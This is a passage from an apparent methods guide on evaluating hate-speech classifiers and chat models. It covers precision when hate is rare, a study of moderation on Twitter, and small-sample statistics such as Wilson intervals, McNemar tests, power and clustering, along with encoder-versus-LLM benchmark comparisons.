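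Scores also help to explain a low recall. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) took hate probabilities from eight chat models and flagged texts using a threshold of 0.5. The small model Qwen 3-4B caught only 24% of hate against Muslims and 52% of hate against LGBTQ+ people. The model might be bad at recognising hate, or the threshold might be too high for it, as may have happened to the version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen. AUC, which the paper also reports, can distinguish these cases because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether they are accurate probabilities. In older chat models, though, the scores were only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

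With scores from both models, a tester can compare their full ROC curves. AUC is a convenient summary, but it gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including ones that no moderator would accept. If a moderator can tolerate false alarms on at most 2% of harmless messages, recall at a 2% false positive rate is more useful.

### How rarity changes precision

Precision depends on recall (R), the false positive rate (F) and the base rate (B):

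precision = R × B / (R × B + F × (1 − B))

Suppose a model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a balanced test, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. Now suppose 0.29% of texts are hateful, the average that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found on Twitter. Of 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful, and the model flags 261 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,710 others, or about 4,986. Its precision is then 261 / 5,247, or about 5%.

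The model's recall and false positive rate are unchanged, but there are far more harmless texts for it to misclassify. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of harmless tweets, or roughly one in 380. A test with 20 harmless controls can't show whether a model's false positive rate is that low.

| Share of texts that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
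| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.29% | 5% |

Accuracy is even more misleading when hate is rare, since a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.71% of the time. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, therefore uses precision and recall as its main measures.

Models that look equally good on a test can also perform differently when harm is rare. Gemini and Claude had almost identical F1 scores, but if they kept the recall and false positive rates that Muminovic measured, their precision at a base rate of 0.29% would be about 2.6% and 8.7%. At such a low base rate, precision depends mostly on the ratio of recall to false positive rate, which is about 9 for Gemini and 33 for Claude.

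The false positive rate in this calculation should be measured on a random sample of the messages the system will screen. A rate measured on a test set full of harmless messages that resemble hate speech would probably make precision look too low, because most ordinary messages are nothing like hate speech. The base rate depends on which messages the system screens. If it screens only messages that users have reported, and a fifth of those are hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 82%.

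### A representative day on Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, measured detection on tweets that were not selected for being hateful. They drew 540,000 tweets for annotation from all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. The annotated tweets came from eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled each one hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. The detection results come from random samples of 30,000 tweets per language or country. Of the 240,000 tweets in the language samples, 706 were hateful.

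For each language, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded public classifiers, together with Perspective's identity attack score and GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning any of them. They gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and had it answer 1 or 0, which produced a single point on the precision-recall curve. For the others, they calculated average precision, which summarises the whole curve. It ranks the tweets from highest score to lowest and averages the precision down to each hateful tweet. If the only three hateful tweets were in places 1, 4 and 10, the average precision would be (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6. A random order would score close to the base rate.

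Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages:

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision of Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

The English result is poor for a classifier but far better than chance, since a random ranking would score about 0.002. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 had high recall, but only with very low precision. The paper shows its results as points on a graph without giving the numbers.

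Tonneau and colleagues then read the harmless tweets among the top-scoring 0.5%. The most common kind, offensive tweets that didn't target a protected group, made up 38% of the top 0.5% on average. Others quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling.

The comparison between the classifiers is less certain than the overall result. The researchers picked the best classifier for each sample using the same tweets they used to report its score, which slightly inflates that score. The separate sample from the United States, which had 52 hateful tweets, had the same candidates as the English one, but the best was a BERT classifier with an average precision of 0.07. Perspective closes after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to use it to repeat the study after that date.

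GPT-5.1's precision may be low partly because its prompt defined hate differently from the annotators. The prompt included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, and listed age, disability and caste among the protected characteristics. The annotators' definition, as the paper summarises it, covers incitement to violence and direct attacks, and lists none of those three characteristics. Some of GPT-5.1's false positives may therefore have been hateful under the prompt's definition.

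The study covers all hate speech and doesn't report results for implicit hate separately. A policy about direct attacks may well exclude much implicit hate, such as the remark about the ferry crowd. The results are therefore good evidence of how rarity affects detection, but weak evidence about whether an encoder or a chat model better detects implied hostility.

### Why ranking can work when automatic removal fails

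About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores from the best supervised classifier for each language. Across the eight language samples, that top 3.2% would be 7,680 tweets, of which roughly 353, or one in 22, would be hateful. A platform that automatically removed them all would delete about 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one and miss about half of the hateful tweets.

The same list is useful to human reviewers, because a false positive takes them a little time and the harmless tweet stays online. At 100 tweets an hour, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues assume, a reviewer working through the top 3.2% would find a hateful tweet about every 13 minutes. A reviewer reading tweets in random order would find one about every three hours and 25 minutes. Reviewers also don't need a threshold that separates hateful from harmless tweets, because they can work down the list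 for as long as they have time.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review, with three people checking each tweet. They ranked tweets by hate score × log(1 + early engagement), where early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented about 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of this engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, while the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of turnover.

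Including engagement in the ranking greatly reduces the cost, because 11% of hateful tweets got 80% of the early engagement and two thirds got none. Finding 80% of all hateful English tweets, whether or not anyone reacted to them, would cost 8.2% of revenue. Both estimates assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before it spreads further. This is optimistic, since agreement between the study's annotators had a kappa of only 0.50.

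GPT-5.1 wasn't used to rank the tweets because it gave only yes-or-no answers, so its low precision as a classifier doesn't show that it would rank them badly. Scores from repeated answers or token probabilities might have put more of the hateful tweets near the top.

Ranking may also work less well for implicit hate. If an encoder gives "The ferry crowd have found our park again" a score near zero, the sentence will be too far down the list for any reviewer to reach. A moderator can check for this by mixing hostile test cases into several thousand ordinary messages and counting how many of the test cases rank high enough that reviewers would have time to read them.

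## Comparing two models on a small set of cases

Suppose a tester runs an encoder and a chat model on 40 implicitly hateful cases. The encoder flags 22 of them, a recall of 55%, and the chat model flags 30, a recall of 75%. The gap of 20 percentage points comes from a difference of only eight cases. How strongly this result favours the chat model depends on how often the two models disagreed, which the totals don't show.

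The calculations below assume that the 40 cases are a random sample from a larger pool. If the tester wrote them by hand, that pool is the set of cases this tester might have written, and the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on posts from any real platform.

### An interval for each model

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share such as recall, a good choice with few cases is the Wilson interval:

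(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every possible true recall θ that is within z × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of p. Solving that condition for θ gives the formula.

| | Flagged | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| Chat model | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

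A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same ranges. If every recall from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, then after k flags in n cases, recall has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For 30 flags in 40 cases, this is Beta(31, 11), and its middle 95% runs from 60% to 86%. The interpretation is different because, given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the chat model's recall is in this range.

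The two models' intervals overlap between 60% and 69%, but that doesn't mean the test found no real difference. Both models could have the same recall only if luck had pushed one result down and the other up. Because they were tested on the same cases, much of the luck is shared, which two separate intervals can't take into account. If the 40 cases happen to be unusually hard, both models score lower than they should, but the gap between them may hardly change.

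### Counting the cases where the models disagree

The same totals can come from quite different sets of answers:

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 20 | 16 |
| Only the chat model right | 10 | 14 |
| Only the encoder right | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 4 |

Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better. Only the discordant cases do, where one is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each discordant case would be like a coin flip. McNemar's exact test calculates how likely the coin is to land at least as unevenly as the models did. With b discordant cases won by one model and c by the other,

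p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

For split A, p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096, or about 0.04. For split B, p is about 0.12. Only the result for split A is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, even though each model has the same recall in both splits. Among the splits these totals allow, 8 to 0 gives the lowest p, 0.008, and 18 to 10 gives the highest, 0.18.

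If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about 13.5 discordant cases would favor the chat model and about 5.5 the encoder, which is close to split B. Encoders and chat models tend to make different mistakes, so a tester shouldn't count on a split as clear as A. Published comparisons should include the discordant counts, because readers can't work them out from the two recall figures.

A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant cases, even if one model wins them all. A 5–0 split gives 2/32, or 0.063, and a 6–0 split gives 2/64, or 0.031. A large gap can therefore be inconclusive. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), GPT-4o-mini led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 14.3 points on German questions with incomplete context, but p was 0.39. These figures are consistent with 28 questions and 12 discordant answers, split 8 to 4.

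The exact test is cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often it would wrongly find a difference in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate should be at most 5%, but it never exceeded 3.7%, and it averaged 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. A test this strict also misses many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed:

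mid-p = p − C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c)

The mid-p test lowers p from 0.039 to 0.022 for split A and from 0.115 to 0.078 for split B. A 5 to 0 split of the discordant cases is then enough for significance. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%, but the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. That seems a bit strong for a tester who wants a guarantee and can accept missing more differences, but the tester has to choose between the tests before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone with a 5 to 0 split could pick whichever test gives the preferred answer.

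### How large the difference could be

A p-value doesn't show how much better the chat model might be. To estimate this, score each case +1 if only the chat model is right, −1 if only the encoder is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap in recall. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) shows, their average square is simply the share of discordant cases, so the variance is

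(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

More disagreement therefore makes the gap less certain, even when the gap itself stays the same.

The Bonett–Price interval uses this variance with a small adjustment. It adds one discordant case to each side and two cases to the total, so that b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is then

(b′ − c′) ± 1.96 × √((b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²)/(n + 2))

For split A, the chat model's advantage is between 3 and 36 percentage points. For split B, it is between −2 and 40 points, so the encoder could be slightly better. Even for split A, where the result is "significant", the advantage could be too small to matter in practice or large enough to easily justify switching models.

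### Why common error bars fail on small sets

Many evaluations use a simpler interval based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For recall, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this approach for language model tests, assuming they have many questions.

With few cases, the simple interval can produce absurd results. If a model flags all 40 hateful cases, p(1 − p) is zero, so the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. If a model flags 2 of 20 harmless cases, the simple interval runs from −3% to 23%, and the Wilson interval from 3% to 30%.

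Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, "95%" intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

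The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results with replacement and uses the spread of the resamples' averages as the interval, also performed poorly. If a model gets every case right, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has no width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals worked well at all four sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model, and a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions. That method draws many possible combinations of the two accuracies and the correlation between the models' answers, and gives more weight to those that fit the observed counts.

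A Bayesian method can give the probability that one model is better. The simplest version assumes, before seeing the data, that all possible shares of the four outcomes in the table above are equally plausible. The probability that the chat model has the higher recall is then 99% for split A and 96% for split B. The 96% sounds much more convincing than a p of 0.12, but both come from the same data. The 96% concerns only one direction, and the remaining 4% is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.078.

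Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated this kind of simulation with many more methods. The paper introduces evalstats, a free program that chooses methods suited to small tests. For yes-or-no results it uses the Wilson interval for one model, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two, and McNemar's mid-p test. The table shows how often intervals that should be right 95% of the time contained the true value in Arawjo's simulated data:

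| Interval | 15 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model: central limit theorem | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| One model: Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Two models: basic bootstrap | 63% | 76% | 83% | 89% |
| Two models: Bowyer and colleagues' method | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Two models: Bonett–Price | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The simulated data deliberately includes extreme situations, such as models with only 2% accuracy. On samples from real benchmarks, the bootstrap was right 83% of the time with 15 cases and about 95% with 80 or more. The bootstrap is therefore more reliable than the table suggests, but still a poor choice for a few dozen cases.

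The two papers agree about single models but differ on how to compare two. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried did badly on small paired tests, but they seem not to have tried Bonett–Price. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its worst result in any simulated situation was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method. Bonett–Price is also much faster, and the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases. With 40 cases the difference hardly matters, and a tester can calculate the Bonett–Price interval on a pocket calculator.

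The sources also differ on how small a test can be. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with as few as three questions and deliberately set no minimum. The evalstats program does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, so it is better seen as a safeguard than as a mathematical limit. A Wilson interval for ten cases is still valid, but very wide.

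*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses McNemar's exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant cases, but also reports a bootstrap interval. The two can contradict each other. Suppose the models disagree on 5 of 40 cases and the chat model is right on all five. The exact p is 0.063. In a bootstrap, the chat model fails to come out ahead only if a resample includes none of those five cases. The probability of that is (35/40)^40, or about 0.005, which doubles to a two-sided p of about 0.01. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI email assistants, chose the exact test because 20 of its 114 comparisons had fewer than ten discordant cases.

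### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) estimates the smallest gap that a McNemar test will usually detect. Rearranging its approximation gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × d / gap²

where d is the share of discordant cases. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. This chance is called the power of the test. The table assumes independent cases and correct labels.

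| True gap in recall | 20% of cases discordant | 30% discordant | 50% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 158 cases | 236 cases | 393 cases |
| 20 points | 40 cases | 59 cases | 99 cases |
| 30 points | impossible | 27 cases | 44 cases |

One entry is impossible because the gap between the two models can't be larger than the share of cases on which they disagree. The counts cover only hateful cases, so harmless controls are additional.

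The exact test needs somewhat more cases than the formula gives. Fagerland and colleagues found that it needed an average of 49 pairs across 15 situations to detect a 25-point gap with 80% power, compared with 43 for the mid-p test. They warn against using these averages to plan a study, because the number depends heavily on the situation.

With 40 cases and a true gap of 20 points, the approximation gives a power of about 64% if the models disagree on 30% of cases, and about 43% if they disagree on half. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that no such gap exists. Larger tests can have the same problem. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, comparisons on 200 questions could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 8 to 10 points, while the improvements reported in that field were 1 to 5 points.

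Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 12 discordant cases out of 40, the exact test is significant only if one model wins at least ten, which means an observed gap of at least 20 points. If the true gap is 10 points, any significant result with that many discordant cases must show a gap at least twice as large as the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example with 500 cases, a true gap of 2 points, and models that usually agree. The power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average.

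### Harmless controls need their own intervals

The example so far includes only hateful cases. Suppose the tester adds 20 harmless controls and the chat model flags none of them. The Wilson interval for its false positive rate still runs from 0% to 16%.

If hate is as rare as it was on Twitter, a model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate in that range could have a precision anywhere from below 2% to 100%. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 0.26% of harmless texts. To bring the upper limit down to that rate, the model would have to judge about 1,500 harmless texts without a false flag.

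Twenty controls can still reveal a serious problem. If a model flags 12 of them, the interval for its false positive rate is 39% to 78%, and even the low end is unacceptable. The tester can also use McNemar's test to compare the models on the controls, but should keep this separate from the test on hateful cases. Suppose only the chat model is right on ten hateful cases, and only the encoder is right on ten harmless ones. The combined result is a tie, but a moderator would probably want to know that the chat model catches more hate and raises more false alarms.

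An interval for F1 needs a different method. Bowyer and colleagues count the hateful texts that were flagged, the hateful texts that were not, and the same two groups for harmless texts. They add one to each of the four counts and use a Dirichlet distribution to generate many plausible sets of shares for the four groups. They calculate F1 for each set and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

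### Related cases and categories

All these calculations assume that a model's result on one case doesn't help predict its result on the next. That fails if the 40 cases are ten subjects with four wordings each. A model that can't interpret "off the ferry" may miss all four ferry cases, and those misses amount to a single failure.

A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, 40 cases count as only 16 independent cases. Miller found that accounting for groups made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. HateCheck's repeated templates have the same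 structure as MGSM.

Miller's correction, clustered standard errors, also relies on the central limit theorem. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals missed the true value too often on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping was accurate at every size. A simpler option is to give each subject one result. Suppose the chat model's ten wins in split A all come from three subjects and the encoder's two wins come from a fourth. The score is then 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 2, and p rises from 0.04 to 0.63. This loses some information but stops one gap in a model's knowledge from counting several times.

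Splitting the results by type of hate causes the opposite problem, because each part is too small to test. Here is one way split A could break down:

| Type | Cases | Only chat model right | Only encoder right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded references | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Stereotypes | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sarcasm | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Arguments for exclusion | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
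| All | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |

The difference between the two models is not significant for any of the four types. If the chat model flags nine of the ten coded references and the encoder flags five, the confidence intervals for their detection rates are 60% to 98% and 24% to 76%. This evidence is much too weak to support a claim that the chat model is better at coded references but not at sarcasm.

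We can validly test whether either model is better overall by adding up the discordant cases across types, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* does across tasks. Bowyer and colleagues warn that results from different tasks don't come from the same distribution, so a large total can't justify treating them as one sample. McNemar's test largely avoids this problem, because if the models are equally good at every task, each discordant case is equally likely to favor either model, however hard the task. But a combined test can hide opposite effects. If only the chat model is right on six coded references and only the encoder is right on six arguments for exclusion, the total is a tie.

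### Several models or prompts

The more models or prompts a tester tries, the more likely it is that at least one will look impressive by chance. If a tester compares eight equally good prompts with one encoder, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, independent comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Because the comparisons share the same cases and encoder, the real chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

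Arawjo shows how unreliable it can be to pick a winner from a small sample. In the experiment, a small model sorted 120 customer support messages using eight different prompts. In 43% of repeated draws of 20 messages, the prompt with the best score wasn't the best on the full set. evalstats could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 messages, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

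Holm's method corrects p-values by multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. If the p-value of 0.039 from split A was the smallest of eight, it becomes 0.31. Arawjo found that other methods lose less power when tests share cases, and recommends Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 cases and usually the Romano–Wolf procedure for 30 or more. For intervals, evalstats uses the Šidák correction, which widens each one so that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once.

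It is better to avoid the problem by using separate practice cases to choose one prompt, which leaves only one comparison and no need for correction. If several comparisons are unavoidable, the tester can write down the important ones in advance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) did this for 28 of its 40 tests, labelled the others exploratory, and reported corrected p-values both for the 28 and for all 40.

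### Repeated runs don't add cases

Running a chat model ten times on 40 cases produces 400 answers, but it is a mistake to count them as 400 separate cases. An encoder gives the same answers every time, so counting ten of its runs this way would make its confidence interval much narrower without adding any information.

Repetition does reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from a chat model's own randomness. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

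variance = (variation between cases + variation between runs / K) / n

Increasing K, the number of runs, shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly between 0% and 100% from case to case, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four runs by half, and no number of runs by more than two thirds. Ten runs would make an interval about 37% narrower. Treating the 400 answers as separate cases would make it 68% narrower, greatly overstating the precision.

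The right approach is to average each case's answers and then analyse the 40 averages. These averages aren't yes-or-no results, so McNemar's test doesn't apply directly. A tester who wants to use it can take a majority vote for each case, as long as the system would also use majority votes in practice.

A model's total score can stay stable even when many of its verdicts on individual items vary randomly between runs. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one family of problems and 8 of 18 on a retest, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them. It made no errors on the valid twins of those items in either run. The retest suggests that the model's overall rate was fairly steady, but someone who saw only the first run might have drawn false conclusions about which flaws it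 could recognise.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less variable, because this changes the model's behaviour. In the same example, a temperature of zero removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between cases by the same amount. Someone who plans to use the model at temperature zero should still test it that way.

### Labels from another model

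Arawjo's results are another strong reason to have people label the cases. The paper simulated studies in which researchers treated a language model's scores as correct. This was unsafe even when the model agreed well with people. For yes-or-no judgements, higher agreement reduced false positives, but in one condition with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect", about 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist.

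This happens because a model's mistakes may favour one side, which can create a false difference, whereas random mistakes tend to blur a real one. In a demonstration with real student essays on four topics, six language models together agreed well with trained raters (kappa = 0.66). The models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had rated essays on one topic too generously and essays on another slightly too harshly.

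To prevent such errors, Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the cases, and the researcher measures how far the model's scores differ from theirs, then adjusts the final estimate for that error and the uncertainty about it. The evalstats program requires at least 50 cases and 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo suggests 30. The correction is therefore useful for larger studies but not for a set of 40 cases.

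### An early example: AutoMod

An early test of chat models on implicit hate had even fewer cases. Suzor and Nelson developed AutoMod, an experimental tool that uses large language models to detect covert hate speech. They compared its results with decisions by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's difficult moderation decisions. The tool approximated the Board's result in 13 of the 15 hate speech decisions released up to late 2023.

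The Wilson interval for 13 of 15 is 62% to 96%. This is clearly better than a coin flip, and the cases were hard, so the result was encouraging at the time. But Suzor and Nelson also used the Board's decisions to calibrate the tool, so its accuracy on new decisions may well have been lower. They describe the sample as small and the work as early-stage.

In the project's later results, the ranking of four models, all now old, differed between two prompts. With one kind of prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on Oversight Board cases, at 0.88, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. With a prompt that combined eight "experts", Claude had the lowest, at 0.78, and the others scored between 0.79 and 0.82. The project's page doesn't give the number of cases behind these figures, so it's impossible to tell whether the order changed because of the prompt or by chance.

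### What a small set can show

Even one case can show that a failure exists. If a model flags "An islander family has moved in next door. Time to put the kettle on." every time the tester runs it, the model makes that kind of mistake, and no statistics are needed. A few more cases can show that a failure is common. If an encoder misses all eight of a varied set of coded references, the Wilson interval for its recall on such cases is 0% to 32%. This rules out good performance, though eight cases couldn't distinguish a recall of 5% from one of 25%.

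The pattern of failures can also suggest what to test next. In the breakdown by type, the chat model had its clearest lead, 4 to 0, on coded references. The tester noticed this lead only after looking at four types, so the same cases can't confirm it. But it fits the idea that encoders lack the background knowledge to understand such references, and new cases could test that idea.

For example, the tester could write new coded references and run the encoder on each one twice, once alone and once after the line "Most islanders come over on the ferry." If the line lets the encoder catch an extra 30% of the cases and doesn't make it miss any that it caught without the line, about 27 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The tester should also add the line to harmless messages about the ferry. If the encoder starts flagging those too, it is probably reacting to the word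 "islanders" rather than using the information.

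## What comparisons found when the encoder had matching training data

An encoder fine-tuned on part of a dataset usually beats a zero-shot chat model on the rest of it. This lead tends to shrink or disappear when the encoder is trained on a different dataset, so much of the lead seems to come from fitting one dataset's subjects and labelling habits. Fine-tuning also improves chat models a great deal, and they then often match or beat encoders.

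### Seventeen tasks in English

Edman and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 17 tasks from nine datasets. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the pooled training data and named the result HIPPO. They compared HIPPO with GPT-5-mini, prompted zero-shot, and with the best published score they found for each task. Encoders produced 13 of those 17 published scores, seven of them as ensembles, which combine several models' answers.

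The first column below gives the average score over all the tasks, mostly in macro-F1. The second covers only the five yes-or-no tasks on whether a text is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynistic.

| | All 17 tasks | Five detection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, zero-shot | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| HIPPO, trained without the tested dataset | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3, trained on the tested dataset alone | 68.0 | 77.0 |
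| Best published systems | 68.5 | 80.3 |
| HIPPO | 70.3 | 78.2 |

The best published systems lead GPT-5-mini by 13 points overall but by only 6 on plain detection. Many of the other tasks have little to do with noticing harm. One involves rewriting a toxic comment more politely, and several involve sorting hateful posts into a dataset's own categories. The published scores are also probably a little too high, because each is the best of many attempts at a public test.

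GPT-5-mini beat the published record on three tasks, but only one win was large. It scored 58.0, against the record of 51.1, at identifying whether an offensive post in the HASOC19 dataset has a target. It also beat HIPPO on that task, on a similar one from OffensEval, and on HatEval19's test of hate speech against women and immigrants, where it scored 66.8 to HIPPO's 56.8. Qwen3 scored higher before fine-tuning than after on all three of these tasks, so matching training data doesn't always help.

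None of the 17 tasks tests implicit hate. Edman and colleagues used the Implicit Hate Corpus only to train HIPPO to write out what a post implies.

### Implicit hate speech

Cheremetiev and colleagues, in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, did test implicit hate. They worked mainly with embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Developers build the larger ones from language models like those behind chat systems. Cheremetiev and colleagues put a small classifier on top of each model and fine-tuned it on the Implicit Hate Corpus, leaving out the explicit hate. They then tested it on held-out tweets from the corpus and on three other datasets. These are the macro-F1 scores:

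| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, best earlier result | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (2 billion) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (7 billion) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

Small encoders can keep up with much larger models when they have matching training data. On the corpus all three models were trained on, Jasper beat RoBERTa by only 1.1 points despite being many times larger, and Qwen3 did worse than RoBERTa. Among models trained and tested on SBIC, a BERT classifier called ConPrompt came first with 88.9, ahead of NV-Embed with 87.0. On unfamiliar datasets, however, NV-Embed was 13 to 23 points ahead of RoBERTa.

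The largest of those gaps, on DynaHate, is partly unfair to RoBERTa because the dataset includes texts that people wrote to fool a RoBERTa classifier. A BERT model trained the same way as the RoBERTa model in this comparison scored 56.1 on DynaHate, though it did worse than RoBERTa on the other three datasets.

Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned every model they tested, so their results don't show how a chat model does with only a prompt. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, compared prompted chat models with a fully trained ModernBERT, and gave the chat models a definition of each label. SMARTER is also the name of their training method. A model writes explanations for both the right and the wrong labels of a small set of examples, and then trains to prefer the explanations for the right ones. They used two tasks based on the Implicit Hate Corpus, with these macro-F1 scores:

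| Model | Examples | Harmless, implicit or explicit? | Which type of implicit hate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | all training data | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all training data | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SMARTER | up to 256 per class | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 per class, in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-chat | none | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16 per class, in the prompt | 0.60 | 0.40 |

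In the last column's task, which the paper calls "Implicit Hate", every tweet is implicitly hateful, and the model picks which of six types it belongs to, such as irony or incitement. ModernBERT scored 0.64 and zero-shot GPT-5-chat scored 0.58, but this doesn't show that ModernBERT is better at detecting implicit hate.

The three-way task is closer to detection. ModernBERT scored about the same as GPT-4.1 and much higher than zero-shot GPT-5-chat. However, a model also loses points for labeling an explicitly hateful tweet as implicit, a mistake many moderators wouldn't mind. Small differences in score mean little here too, because GPT-5-chat's few-shot score ranged from 0.54 to 0.65 depending on which examples were randomly chosen.

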